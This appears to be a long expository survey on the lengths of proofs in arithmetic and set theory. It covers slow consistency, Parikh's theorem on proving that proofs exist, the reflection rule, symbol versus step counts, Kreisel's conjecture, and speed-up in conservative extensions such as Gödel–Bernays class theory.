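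F is a computable function that grows faster than every provably total function of PA. It belongs to a hierarchy that starts with F₀(n) = n + 1. Each later function applies the previous one n + 1 times, so F₁(n) = 2n + 1, F₂ grows exponentially and F₃ grows like a tower of twos. The first function after all those with finite indices takes n to Fₙ₊₁(n), and the construction continues through infinite indices, called ordinals. F is the function at the ordinal ε₀, the first function in the hierarchy that PA cannot prove total. F(0) is 1, and F(1) exceeds a tower of a googolplex twos.

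F(x) exists for every x, so the condition always holds and Con*(PA), like Con(PA), is true. But PA does not prove that the condition always holds, so Con*(PA) is a weaker axiom than Con(PA). Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann showed that PA does not prove Con*(PA), and that PA + Con*(PA) does not prove Con(PA). Con*(PA) is equivalent to the ordinary consistency statement for a different list of PA's axioms, in which induction for IΣₙ appears only at step F(n).

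Freund and Pakhomov (2017) prove in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for PA + Con*(PA). The first part of each proof is a theorem, provable even in IΣ₁, that for every x, if F(x) exists, then PA + Con*(PA) has no proof of a contradiction with at most x symbols. The second part is a proof in PA that F(n) exists for the particular n.

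Calculating F(n) would take far too long, so the second part uses transfinite induction, which extends ordinary induction to ordinals. Let ω be the first infinite ordinal. The existence of F(n) follows from induction up to a tower of n + 1 copies of ω. Gerhard Gentzen had shown that induction up to ω^α for one property follows from induction up to α for a more complicated property, so each level of the tower adds one step and requires a more complicated formula. In Gentzen's version, the new formula contains the old one twice, so the formula's length doubles at each level. Freund and Pakhomov rewrite it so that the old formula occurs only once, as in the truth definitions, which keeps the proof's length polynomial in n.

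Any proof in PA + Con*(PA) of that theory's own consistency up to n needs at least n^ε symbols. PA can prove the same statement with a number of symbols polynomial in n, so adding the slow consistency statement Con*(PA) shortens proofs of these sentences at most polynomially.

Adding the slow consistency statement Con*(PA) to PA doesn't shorten proofs of the finite consistency statements Con(PA, n) much. If PA + Con*(PA) had a contradiction of n symbols, PA could verify this in a polynomial number of symbols. By the theorem of Freund and Pakhomov, PA also proves in a polynomial number of symbols that there is no such contradiction, so PA itself would have a contradiction of polynomial length. As with ¬Con(PA), the lower bound then implies that PA + Con*(PA) needs at least a fixed power of n symbols to prove Con(PA, n), so slow consistency doesn't give the exponential saving that ordinary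 consistency does.

Pudlák conjectures that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(PA + Con(PA), n). Checking all strings gives proofs of exponential length. Proving the conjecture would show that P ≠ NP. Freund (2018), in *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, describes the question as wide open. Pavel Hrubeš had already found an unprovable axiom whose addition leaves finite consistency easy to prove, but it was a self-referential sentence built for the purpose. Slow consistency is a more natural example of such an axiom.

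The method of Freund and Pakhomov cannot refute the conjecture. Suppose their general theorem held with Con(PA) in place of Con*(PA). Then PA would prove that, for every n, PA proves Con(PA + Con(PA), n). Con(PA) implies that any purely universal sentence PA proves is true, so PA + Con(PA) would prove that Con(PA + Con(PA), n) holds for every n. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

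None of this conflicts with the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. Since PA does not prove Con*(PA), adding it gives speed-up over PA by every computable function. But the theorem guarantees only that infinitely many sentences get much shorter proofs, and these need not include finite consistency statements. Its proof gives disjunctions of the form "Con*(PA) or φ". Some of these need enormously long PA-proofs, even though PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for PA + Con*(PA).

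## Can a theory save work by proving only that a proof exists?

A PA-proof of Pr(A) establishes that A has a PA-proof without containing one, and it can be far shorter than any PA-proof of A. Rohit Parikh, in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971), showed that no primitive recursive function limits the difference:

For every primitive recursive function g, PA has a theorem A whose shortest proof has more than g(m) symbols, where m is the number of symbols in the shortest PA-proof of Pr(A).

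In *Provable Fixed Points in IΔ0 + Ω1*, Carbone (1991) states the theorem for the code numbers of proofs instead of their lengths. Code numbers grow exponentially with length, so a faster-growing g makes up for the difference.

In PA, the shortest proof of a sentence can't be much shorter than the shortest proof that the sentence is provable, because PA can verify any of its own proofs with only a polynomial increase in length.

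### A sentence about the length of its own proofs

De Jongh and Montagna (1989), in *Much Shorter Proofs*, extended Parikh's theorem to every function g that PA proves total. The proof uses a self-referential sentence A for which PA proves:

A ↔ for some m, Pr(A) has a PA-proof of m symbols, and A has no PA-proof of g(m) symbols or fewer

We can assume that g is increasing. The argument has three steps.

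1. Working inside PA, suppose that Pr(A) has a proof, and let m be the length of the shortest one. If A has a proof of at most g(m) symbols, then Pr(A) holds. If it has no such proof, then A is true by the equivalence. A is a Σ₁ sentence ("some number passes this test"), so a calculation proves it, and Pr(A) holds again. PA therefore proves Pr(Pr(A)) → Pr(A).
2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Pr(φ) → φ only when it proves φ. With Pr(A) as φ, this means that PA proves Pr(A).
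3. PA is sound, so Pr(A) is true. A therefore has a PA-proof, and A is true as well. By the equivalence, Pr(A) has a proof of some length m such that every proof of A has more than g(m) symbols. The shortest proof of Pr(A) is no longer than m, so the theorem follows.

The proof of Pr(A) follows a fixed pattern and includes the definition of g and a proof that g is total. The proof of Pr(A) can be short even if g grows very fast.

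Step 1 uses the fact that g(m) exists for every m, so the theorem requires PA to prove that g is total. The theorem can't hold for every computable g. PA is sound, so whenever it proves Pr(A), a search for a PA-proof of A eventually succeeds. Running this search for every PA-proof of up to m symbols that ends in a sentence of the form Pr(A) gives a computable bound on the length of the shortest PA-proof of each such A.

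*Polynomially and superexponentially shorter proofs in fragments of arithmetic* (1992) states Parikh's theorem for every consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms an algorithm can list. Such a theory need not be sound, so step 3 needs a different argument. If A had too short a proof, the theory could confirm this by calculation and refute A, so the theory would be inconsistent.

The proof works because PA proves every sentence that satisfies the equivalence. Self-referential sentences are often unprovable: a sentence equivalent to "PA does not prove this sentence" is Gödel's standard example. Carbone quotes a criterion from an earlier paper by de Jongh and Montagna, *Provable fixed points* (1988), for sentences A that are equivalent to "B(A) has a proof with a smaller code number than any proof of C(A)". Here B and C are built from A using Pr and words such as "and" and "not". PA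 proves every such A exactly when two conditions hold:

- The general laws of provability imply B(A) when A is a trivial truth, such as 0 = 0.
- Let H be the statement "if PA proves B(0 = 1), then PA proves C(0 = 1)". From H and Pr(H), the same laws imply that PA proves 0 = 1, or that PA proves that PA proves 0 = 1, or some longer statement of this kind.

In Parikh's case, B(A) is Pr(A) and C(A) is A. The first condition holds because PA proves that 0 = 0 has a proof. For the second condition, H is the statement "if PA proves Pr(0 = 1), then PA proves 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, if PA proves H, it also proves Pr(0 = 1), and H then implies that PA proves 0 = 1.

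The second condition fails if we exchange B and C, so that the comparison in A favours A over Pr(A). H then becomes "if PA proves 0 = 1, then PA proves Pr(0 = 1)". PA proves this version of H, which has no such consequence. *Much shorter proofs* (Carbone and Montagna, 1990) considers comparisons in which one proof must be shorter than the other by a given provably total function.

Parikh also extended the theorem to repeated uses of the provability predicate Pr. For example, there is a theorem A for which PA has a short proof of Pr(Pr(A)), but every PA-proof of Pr(A) or of A is much longer. We construct A so that it states that, for some m, Pr(Pr(A)) has a proof of length m and neither Pr(A) nor A has a proof of g(m) symbols or fewer. The same three steps then apply, and the argument works for any number of repetitions of Pr.

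### Two cases, one short proof

Pudlak's speed-up theorem gives the same kind of gap for finite consistency statements. Let f be a provably total function that the theorem allows, such as the tower function. For large n, the number of symbols in any T-proof of Con(T, f(n)) is at least a fixed power of f(n). But Pudlak shows that T has a proof of Pr(Con(T, f(n))) whose length is on the order of log n symbols.

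The short proof begins with a general statement: for every y, T proves Con(T, y). There are two cases.

- If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including Con(T, y).
- If T is consistent, no string of up to y symbols is a T-proof of a contradiction. T can verify this by checking all of them, and the record of that check is a T-proof of Con(T, y).

T can carry out this argument without determining which case holds. The argument has a fixed length because y is a variable in it. In the second case, the check may take exponentially many steps, but T only has to prove that the record exists.

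T proves that f(x) exists for every x, so it can apply the general statement to f(n). Let y be the value of f(n). T proves by calculation that f(n) = y, and it proves Con(T, y), so it proves Con(T, f(n)). T can prove all of this once for a variable x in place of n. Substituting the numeral for n then adds on the order of log n symbols.

T cannot remove Pr from the general statement because, if T were inconsistent, it would still prove Con(T, y) for every y, even though those sentences would be false for large y. Removing Pr would give "for every y, Con(T, y)", which is Con(T), and a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

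### Getting from Pr(A) to A

PA needs an extra rule or axiom to turn a short proof of Pr(A) into a short proof of A. With the reflection rule, which Henk (2016), in *Nonstandard Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, calls Parikh's rule, one more line is enough:

1. Pr(A) (proved in PA)
2. A (by the reflection rule)

With the reflection axioms, the proof has two more lines:

1. Pr(A) (proved in PA)
2. Pr(A) → A (a reflection axiom)
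3. A (from the two lines above)

If A is Con(PA, f(n)), both proofs have on the order of log n symbols. The two methods differ in what else they prove.

The rule that infers φ from a proof of Pr(φ) adds no theorems to PA. The axioms Pr(φ) → φ do, because the axiom for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. The rule cannot be applied to 0 = 1, because PA does not prove Pr(0 = 1).

The reflection axioms can also shorten proofs more than the reflection rule can. By the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, PA with the reflection axioms has speed-up over PA by every computable function, because PA does not prove all the reflection axioms. The reflection rule gives speed-up by every provably total function of PA, but not by every computable function, because anything proved with the rule also has an ordinary PA-proof that a search will find.

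Using the rule several times can save more than using it once. Suppose a proof uses the rule once, to get from Pr(B) to B, and then derives A from B. Without the rule, PA can prove Pr(B) and Pr(B → A), and conclude Pr(A). This PA-proof of Pr(A) is only polynomially longer than the original proof. Similarly, a proof that uses the rule twice can be converted into a PA-proof of Pr(Pr(A)), and so on. Lindström proved in *On Parikh Provability* (2006) that PA can verify this conversion for all proofs that use the rule, and Henk gives a proof in a much weaker theory.

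Parikh's extension gives a theorem A for which PA has a short proof of Pr(Pr(A)) but no short proof of Pr(A) or A. Using the rule that infers A from Pr(A) twice gives a short proof of A. A short proof of A that used the rule only once would convert into a short PA-proof of Pr(A), which does not exist.

The rule must apply only to sentences. PA proves "for every y, Pr(Con(PA, y))" by the two-case argument, so if the rule allowed free variables, a single use would give Con(PA).

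### The saving in a weaker arithmetic

The two-case argument assumes that T can prove the existence of exponentially long strings. Some weak theories of arithmetic can't do this in general. For example, IΔ₀ + Ω₁ does not prove that 2ˣ exists for every x. This theory extends Robinson arithmetic (Q) with induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, as in "for every x below z", and with the axiom Ω₁, which states that for every x, a number of roughly the size x^(log x) exists.

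Hájek, Montagna and Pudlák (1993), in *Abbreviating Proofs Using Metamathematical Rules*, found that this theory still has very short proofs that some long proofs exist. Their sentences concern neither consistency nor their own proofs. Let 2ₙ be a tower of n twos, so that 2₃ = 16 and 2₄ = 65,536, and let Eₙ be the sentence "a tower of 2ₙ twos exists". For T = IΔ₀ + Ω₁, Pudlak gives these bounds:

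- T proves Pr(Eₙ) in n^O(1) symbols, meaning at most a fixed power of n.
- The shortest T-proof of Eₙ has Ω(2ₙ) symbols, meaning at least a constant times 2ₙ for large n.

E₄ states that a tower of 65,536 twos exists. For E₅, the tower's height is 2^65,536, and the lower bound for a direct proof grows by the same factor. The proof of Pr(Eₙ) has only polynomial length, so the reflection rule gives a non-elementary speed-up over this theory.

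T can prove that a particular tower exists by using definable initial segments. A definable initial segment is a property J that provably holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. T may not prove that every number has J, because it lacks the necessary induction axiom. From J, we define a new property J′:

x has J′ if 2ˣ exists and adding 2ˣ to any number with J gives another number with J.

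The number 0 has J′, because 2⁰ = 1 and whenever a number has J, so does the next. If x has J′, so does x + 1, because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹. J′ is therefore another definable initial segment. If x has J′, then 2ˣ has J, because 0 has J and 0 + 2ˣ = 2ˣ.

Repeating the construction k times gives a chain of properties. The number 0 has the last property, so 1 has the one before it, 2 has the one before that, and so on through 4, 16 and 65,536. A chain of length k therefore gives a proof that a tower of about k twos exists. As with the truth definitions, rewriting each formula so that it mentions the previous one only once keeps the proof's length polynomial in k.

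For Eₙ, the height k is 2ₙ, so this proof is far too long to write out. To prove Pr(Eₙ), T only has to show that a number coding the proof exists. This number is at most about exponential in a power of 2ₙ, so it is smaller than a tower of slightly more than n twos. A much shorter chain of properties lets T prove that this smaller tower exists, and the number of symbols in that proof is polynomial in n.

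Carbone shows that results of Parikh's kind also hold in IΔ₀ + Ω₁. Step 1 of the self-referential argument used the fact that every true Σ₁ sentence has a proof. PA can prove this fact, but Verbrugge had shown that IΔ₀ + Ω₁ can't prove it in general if NP ≠ co-NP, a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity.

Carbone replaces this fact with a weaker principle due to Albert Visser. Suppose the theory proves a Σ₁ sentence s from the assumption that each of finitely many Σ₁ sentences, if true, has a proof. By Visser's principle, the theory then proves s without the assumption. IΔ₀ + Ω₁ proves that this principle holds for sentences, and the principle is strong enough to replace step 1.

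### Why consistency does not make the rule safe

The reflection rule is safe for a theory whose Σ₁ theorems are all true, but it can make a merely consistent theory inconsistent.

For example, let T be PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but false. T proves that PA has a proof of 0 = 1. T contains PA, so T also proves that T has a proof of 0 = 1. A single use of the reflection rule then gives 0 = 1.

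This theory also has a short proof of Pr(A) for every sentence A, true or false, because it proves that T is inconsistent and that an inconsistent theory proves everything. For any computable function f, there is a theorem A of T whose proofs in T are all longer than f(n), where n is the length of the short proof of Pr(A). But the short proof is no evidence for A, since T has an equally short proof of Pr(¬A).

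A contradiction may appear only after several uses of the rule. Let T be PA with the added axiom "PA proves that PA is inconsistent". T is consistent, and by Löb's theorem it does not prove "T is inconsistent". But T does prove that "T is inconsistent" is provable in T. The first use of the rule therefore gives "T is inconsistent", and the second gives 0 = 1. Similar axioms with more repetitions of "PA proves that" can delay the contradiction for any number of uses.

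T with the rule is consistent exactly when T proves none of the sentences 0 = 1, Pr(0 = 1), Pr(Pr(0 = 1)) and so on. Equivalently, T, T + Con(T), T + Con(T + Con(T)) and so on must all be consistent. Assuming Con(T) guarantees only that the first of these theories is consistent.

PA meets all of them because it is sound, but it can't prove this. Henk shows that PA does not even prove "if PA is consistent, then PA with the reflection rule is consistent", although the two systems have the same theorems. A weak theory of arithmetic can prove that PA with the reflection rule is consistent if and only if PA with all the reflection axioms Pr(A) → A is consistent. Proving either system consistent therefore takes an equally strong assumption, even though only the axioms prove anything new.

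## Does it matter whether length is counted in symbols or in steps?

The theorems so far measure a proof by its symbols. Gödel's announcement of 1936, that each higher order of arithmetic has speed-up over the one below by every computable function, is usually read as a claim about steps, the number of lines in a proof however long each line is. Buss also credits Gödel with a stronger claim, that the speed-up is unbounded:

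For some fixed number k, the higher theory proves infinitely many theorems of the lower theory in at most k steps each, but the number of steps the lower theory needs to prove these theorems has no upper bound.

If length is counted in symbols, sentences with proofs of at most k symbols in the higher theory cannot require arbitrarily long proofs in the lower one. Only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols, so they prove only finitely many sentences. Of those that the lower theory also proves, one requires the longest proof there, and the length of that proof is a bound for all of them.

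Accounts differ on whether Gödel counted symbols or steps. Krajíček (1989) reports in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs* that Georg Kreisel told him Gödel counted symbols. But if Gödel did claim unbounded speed-up, he must have been counting steps.

### Why steps are harder

A line of a proof can have any length. One logical axiom scheme makes every sentence of the form P → (Q → P) an axiom, so infinitely many sentences have one-line proofs.

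Two of the main arguments about symbols fail when length is counted in steps. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's proof relies on searching all strings of up to N symbols, but no search can get through all proofs of up to N steps. The lower bound for Con(T, n) uses the fact that T can check any of its own proofs with a proof that is not much longer. But a ten-line proof may have a googolplex of symbols, and T may need far more than ten lines to check it.

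The step count also depends heavily on the choice of axioms. A method due to William Craig replaces the axioms of PA with all sentences of the form "A and k = k", where k is the code number of a PA-proof of A. An algorithm can recognise these axioms by decoding k and checking the proof. The theorems stay the same, but now every theorem A has a three-line proof:

1. A and k = k (an axiom)
2. (A and k = k) → A (an axiom of logic)
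3. A (from the two lines above)

With this list of axioms, no stronger theory can save more than two steps on any theorem of PA. But the first line of the new proof contains the whole original proof, coded as a number k. In binary, k has about as many digits as the original proof has symbols, so the new proof is no shorter in symbols. Pudlak states a version of Craig's method that changes symbol lengths at most polynomially.

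Theorems about steps therefore assume that the axioms come from finitely many schemes. A scheme is a pattern, such as P → (Q → P) or the induction scheme of PA, in which any formula can replace each letter. Some schemes have a side condition, such as "x does not occur in P". These conditions must be simple because, as Krajíček points out, the pattern P with the condition "P is a theorem" would turn any theory into a single scheme with one-line proofs.

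### Parikh's theorem

Parikh (1973), in *Some results on the length of proofs*, studied a version of PA called PA*, which has no function symbols for addition and multiplication. Instead, it has a relation that holds of x, y and z when x + y = z, and another for x · y = z. Its only function symbol is S, for successor, so the numeral for n is 0 with n copies of S in front. These numerals are long, but that doesn't affect the number of steps. Parikh proved:

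If, for some k, PA* proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ... in at most k steps, then PA* proves "for every x, φ(x)".

The converse is easy, because substituting a numeral into a general statement takes a fixed number of steps.

The proof uses skeletons, where the skeleton of a proof records which scheme or rule produced each line, and from which earlier lines, but leaves out the formulas. Infinitely many proofs have k steps, but they share finitely many skeletons. For example, in a system with twenty axiom schemes and one rule, modus ponens, which infers Q from P and P → Q, each line of a three-line proof has at most 20 + 3² = 29 possible descriptions. There are therefore at most 29³ = 24,389 skeletons for three-line proofs.

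A skeleton determines equations between unknown formulas. Consider this one:

1. an axiom of the form P → (Q → P)
2. an axiom of the form R → (U → R)
3. the result of applying modus ponens to these two lines

Modus ponens applies if line 2 is the same formula as P. Line 3 is then Q → (R → (U → R)), and any choice of Q, R and U gives a valid proof. So this skeleton proves exactly the sentences of that form. Solving equations between formulas, such as the one between P and line 2, is called unification.

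Unification determines how the formulas in a proof are built from connectives and quantifiers, as far as the skeleton requires. It does not determine the terms, which are the expressions that stand for numbers. In PA*, every term consists of some copies of S followed by 0 or a variable, so the main unknown is the number of copies. Substituting SSSSS0 for x in SSSx gives a term with 3 + 5 copies of S. The conditions on the terms therefore become equations such as a = b + 3 and a + b = c, which involve addition but not multiplication.

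Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition alone, can express these equations, so it has a formula B(n) that is true exactly when one of the finitely many skeletons with at most k lines gives a proof of φ(n). The rest of the argument has four steps.

1. Suppose that every φ(n) has a PA*-proof with at most k steps. Then "for every x, B(x)" is true.
2. Presburger arithmetic proves every true sentence in its language. It therefore proves this one, and so does PA*.
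3. Unification also limits how deeply the connectives and quantifiers in these proofs need to be nested. PA* can define truth up to any fixed depth and prove that everything provable within that depth is true.
4. PA* therefore proves "for every x, φ(x)".

The second step is essential because we assumed only that each φ(n) has a short proof. The completeness of Presburger arithmetic lets PA* prove this for all n at once.

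The formula B(n) also gives an algorithm for deciding whether a sentence has a PA*-proof with at most k steps. It shows that the set of numbers n for which PA* proves φ(n) in at most k steps is the union of a finite set and finitely many arithmetic progressions.

For example, let φ(n) be "n is prime". Every infinite arithmetic progression of natural numbers contains non-primes, and PA* never proves that a non-prime is prime. So for each k, PA* can prove only finitely many numbers prime in at most k steps.

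### Unbounded speed-up

Second-order arithmetic proves that PA* is consistent, that is, "for every x, Con(PA*, x)". It can therefore prove each sentence Con(PA*, n) by substitution, in a number of steps that doesn't depend on n. PA* also proves each of these sentences, by checking finitely many strings. If PA* could prove all of them within some fixed number of steps k, then by Parikh's theorem it would prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Second-order arithmetic therefore has unbounded speed-up over PA*.

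The argument does not need sets of numbers. Adding Con(PA*) to PA* as an axiom gives the same short proofs. So does adding any other sentence "for every x, φ(x)" that PA* does not prove, provided PA* proves each φ(n).

Krajíček extended the result to all higher orders and showed how fast the number of steps grows. The method turns a lower bound on symbols into one on steps. In a system like PA*, with at most one function symbol, which takes a single argument, suppose that a sentence with b symbols has a proof with k steps. Then, for some constant c, it also has a proof with k steps and at most

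2^(2^(c(k + b))) symbols.

The argument sets up equations for the numbers of copies of S, as Parikh did, and uses a known bound on the size of their smallest solution.

Let f(n) be a tower of n twos. The sentence Con(PA*, f(n)) is short, but any PA*-proof of it has at least f(n)^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. The number of steps is therefore at least roughly log log f(n), which is a tower of n − 2 twos. For n = 7, ignoring the constants, that is about 2^65,536 steps. Second-order arithmetic can prove the sentence for every n within the same fixed number of steps.

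### When addition and multiplication are functions

In the usual language of PA, terms such as (x + y) · (x + 1) have branches, so the number of copies of S no longer describes them. The equations between terms become a much harder problem, second-order unification. Buss lists several negative results:

- Warren Goldfarb proved in 1981 that no algorithm can solve second-order unification problems in general.
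- Orevkov, and separately Krajíček and Pudlák, proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary skeleton belongs to an actual proof of a given sentence.
- Buss proved, for one version of first-order logic, that no algorithm can decide whether a sentence has a proof with at most k steps.

So there is no general replacement for the formula B(n), and Parikh's argument does not carry over.

PA and PA* can express and prove the same facts, but they differ in how much fits on one line. With PA's function symbols, a single substitution can introduce a term with a million additions and multiplications. In PA*, a formula must introduce each intermediate result with a separate quantifier, and unification then takes these quantifiers into account.

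The limit on depth does carry over. Krajíček proved that if a sentence has a k-step proof in a system with finitely many schemes, it has one whose depth is at most a constant times k plus the depth of the sentence. Unification leaves the deeper parts of the formulas undetermined, so a short formula such as y = y can replace them.

The sentences "IΣ₁ is consistent", "IΣ₂ is consistent" and so on show how this gives lower bounds. The theories IΣₙ are the parts of PA with limited induction, and PA proves that each of them is consistent. If PA could prove all these sentences in at most k steps, for some fixed k, the proofs would have limited depth and would all fit into a single IΣₘ. IΣₘ would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible. But with Con(PA) as an axiom, a fixed number of steps is enough for every n, so Con(PA) gives unbounded speed-up over PA in the usual language too.

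Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a proof of "for every n, φ(n)" compact if the proofs of all the instances fit into a part of PA with finitely many axioms. A proof is compact in this sense if there is a fixed limit on the number of steps in the proofs of its instances.

Krajíček also applies the depth limit to the Paris–Harrington statement, a theorem about colourings of finite sets. PA proves each instance PH(1), PH(2), PH(3), and so on, but not the general statement. The theory IΣₙ does not prove PH(n), so a PA-proof of PH(n) must have depth greater than n. The number of steps is therefore at least proportional to n, and Krajíček shows that a number proportional to n is enough.

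### Adding an arbitrary axiom

Richard Statman and Buss proved step-count counterparts of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem. A simple example shows why adding an unprovable axiom can give unbounded speed-up. Let T be a theory with finitely many schemes, let α be a sentence that T does not prove, and consider the sentence

α or not not ... not (0 = 0),

with 2n negations. In T + α, this sentence has a three-line proof for every n. Suppose that T could always prove it in at most k steps. For large n, unification would leave the inner part of the chain of negations undetermined. We could then replace that part with a sentence that makes the whole chain false, and the proof would still be valid. T would therefore prove α, which contradicts our assumption.

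The choice between symbols and steps makes a large difference when we add the axiom "there are at least two objects" to pure logic in the language of arithmetic. A computable function limits the speed-up in symbols, but the speed-up in steps is unbounded.

This saving matters little. The sentences get longer as n grows, and a proof in T can remove the negations in a number of steps only proportional to n. If every tautology (a sentence that is true because of its connectives alone) were an axiom of T, a proof could remove them all at once.

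When T has finitely many axioms, as Q does, the search argument also works for steps. By a theorem in Pudlak's chapter, we can compute a limit on the number of symbols in a sentence's shortest proof from the sentence and the number of steps in any one of its proofs. Suppose Q proved all its theorems of the form "α or φ" in at most k steps. A search through all proofs up to the corresponding number of symbols would then decide which sentences Q + ¬α proves. If α is independent of Q, no algorithm can decide this, so no such k exists.

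### Buss's proof of Gödel's claim

*On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gives what Buss describes as the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim. The proof covers every order of arithmetic, with addition and multiplication as functions, and allows every tautology as an axiom.

In the later lecture, Buss explains that finite consistency statements do not seem to work for this purpose. The proof instead uses sentences that assert that they have no short proofs. For PA and second-order arithmetic, let φⱼ be a sentence for which PA proves:

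φⱼ ↔ no PA-proof of φⱼ has at most j steps

With ordinary schemes, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. PA has no proof of φⱼ with at most j steps. If it had one, it could check the proof and so refute φⱼ, which would make PA inconsistent.
2. PA does prove φⱼ. It cannot check all proofs with at most j steps, because there are infinitely many. But it can prove that any such proof could be replaced with one of limited depth, and that everything provable within that depth is true. If φⱼ had such a proof, it would therefore be true, and so would have no such proof.
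3. Second-order arithmetic proves that every theorem of PA is true. It can therefore prove "for every j, φⱼ" once and obtain each φⱼ in a fixed number of steps.

Buss also uses a theorem of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich to put the sentences φⱼ into a simple form. The theorem implies that for any computation, there is a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the computation halts, so each φⱼ can state that such an equation has no solution. A second proof in the 1994 paper avoids self-reference and is loosely based on a method of Statman's.

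### Kreisel's conjecture

Kreisel conjectured that Parikh's theorem also holds for PA in its usual language:

If, for some k, PA proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ... in at most k steps, then PA proves "for every x, φ(x)".

The intuition, as Cavagnetto explains in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, is that if n is large, a short proof of φ(n) cannot use all the information in the numeral for n, so the proof should also work for other numbers.

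Miyatake proved in 1980 that this is correct for fragments of arithmetic with finitely many axioms. Pudlak sketches a different argument. He first converts the proof of φ(n) into a longer one that uses only parts of the sentence being proved and whose number of steps depends only on k and φ. He then treats the numeral for n as an unknown and applies unification. If n is large enough, the solution has S...Sy in place of the numeral, where y is a variable and the number m of copies of S is bounded. The same proof therefore shows that φ holds of every number from m onwards. The theory proves the remaining cases, φ(0), ..., φ(m − 1), separately.

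For full PA, the limit on depth shows that all the proofs need only finitely many axioms in total. This does not settle the conjecture, because a single line can contain an induction axiom with enormous terms. Deriving that axiom from a finite list may take many steps, so the new proofs may no longer have a fixed limit on steps.

Several results cover systems close to the usual one. In 1993, Matthias Baaz and Pudlák proved the conjecture for a theory that has the least number principle only for Σ₁ formulas. The principle is that if some number has a property, a least number has it. In *Kreisel's Conjecture with minimality principle* (2008), Hrubeš proved the conjecture for PA with this principle in place of induction and any choice of function symbols. If infinitely many instances φ(n) have proofs within a fixed number of steps, this system even proves that φ holds for all numbers from some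 point on. But it cannot prove all induction axioms within a fixed number of steps, so the result does not transfer to the usual axioms.

*The Kreisel length-of-proof problem* changes the logic instead. The usual scheme "if P holds of every number, then P(t)" lets a proof introduce an arbitrarily large term t in one line. The paper proves the conjecture for systems in which proofs must build up either the term or the formula in stages.

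The conjecture is false for some lists of axioms. With Craig's axioms, every sentence Con(PA, n) has a three-line proof, but Con(PA) remains unprovable. A less artificial example is PA with all true equations of the form n + m = r and n · m = r between numerals added as axioms. PA already proves these equations, but as axioms they each have a one-line proof, however large the numbers.

In this system, Con(PA, n) has a proof with a fixed number of steps, whatever n is. A polynomial equation can express that a check of all strings of up to n symbols ends without finding a contradiction. The equation has a fixed form, with n as a parameter. Verifying a solution takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications, each of which is one step. The solution may be enormous, but its size does not affect the number of steps.

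The conjecture still appears to be open for PA with its usual axioms in late 2026. If it is true, Parikh's derivation of unbounded speed-up works unchanged in the usual language. Any sentence "for every x, φ(x)" that PA does not prove, although it proves each instance, would give unbounded speed-up on those instances. In particular, PA would need more and more steps to prove Con(PA, n) as n grows. Cavagnetto also uses the conjecture to show that some theory has unbounded speed-up over PA without proving any new sentences of arithmetic, and then proves the same result without assuming the conjecture.

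Even a proof of the conjecture would not show how quickly the number of steps must grow. Buss considers this question for a different finite consistency statement, "no T-proof with at most n steps ends in a contradiction". T can prove this statement with a number of symbols polynomial in n, so a polynomial number of steps is enough. Buss poses as an open problem whether a proof needs at least n^ε steps for some ε > 0. A lower bound of this form is known for symbols. The answer for steps again depends on the axioms, because the bound can fail if PA includes all true equations for sums and products.

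## Can an extension that proves nothing new still shorten proofs?

An extension S of a theory T is conservative if T already proves every sentence in T's language that S proves. Conservative extensions usually have extra vocabulary, such as variables for sets of numbers, which makes intermediate steps easier to state. Cavagnetto showed that such an extension of PA can have unbounded speed-up when proof length is measured in steps. When length is measured in symbols, the speed-up always has a computable bound, because every sentence in T's language that S proves also has a T-proof, which a search will eventually find.

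This bound may still be enormous. Kowalik (2025), in *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory*, observes that the speed-up is usually either at most polynomial or non-elementary.

### Adding classes to set theory

The variables of ZF, the standard set theory (here including the axiom of choice), range only over sets. Gödel–Bernays class theory (GB) also has variables for classes, which are collections of sets that may be too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. For every formula that quantifies only over sets, GB has a class of all sets that satisfy it.

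GB and ZF prove the same sentences about sets. If ZF does not prove such a sentence φ, then some system of objects satisfies the axioms of ZF but not φ. We can enlarge this system by adding a class for every collection that a formula defines. The enlarged system satisfies GB and has the same sets, so GB does not prove φ either.

But GB has much shorter proofs of the finite consistency statements for ZF. To see why, call a class a truth class up to x if it correctly records which formulas of depth at most x are true of which sets. Let I(x) be the statement that a truth class up to x exists.

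1. GB proves I(0), and it proves that I(x) implies I(x + 1). Given a truth class up to x, a formula that refers to this class and quantifies only over sets defines the next one.
2. GB proves that I(x) implies Con(ZF, x). The formulas in a ZF-proof with at most x symbols have depth at most x, so the truth class covers them all. As with the partial truth definitions for PA, it follows that every line of the proof is true and the last line is not 0 = 1.
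3. GB does not prove I(x) for every x. Its induction works for properties that define a class, but I(x) begins with "there is a class", and GB need not provide a class for a formula that quantifies over classes.

If GB proved I(x) for every x, it would prove Con(ZF), a sentence about sets that ZF does not prove. So I is only a definable initial segment, on which GB proves that ZF is consistent. Pudlak credits Solovay with discovering such a segment. Solovay's construction builds a model of ZF together with its truth definition.

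### Reaching large numbers in few steps

To use the segment, GB needs a short proof of I(n) for a large number n. Starting from I(0) and adding 1 each time takes n steps. Doubling is faster, but GB may not be able to prove that 2x has I whenever x does. Solovay's solution is to define a new property K:

x has K if adding x to any number with I gives another number with I.

The number 1 has K, because whenever a number has I, so does the next. If x and y have K, so does x + y, because adding x + y is the same as adding x and then y. Every number with K also has I, because 0 has I and 0 + x = x. GB can therefore prove that a million has I with about twenty doublings and a few additions. In general, proving I(n) takes on the order of (log n)² symbols.

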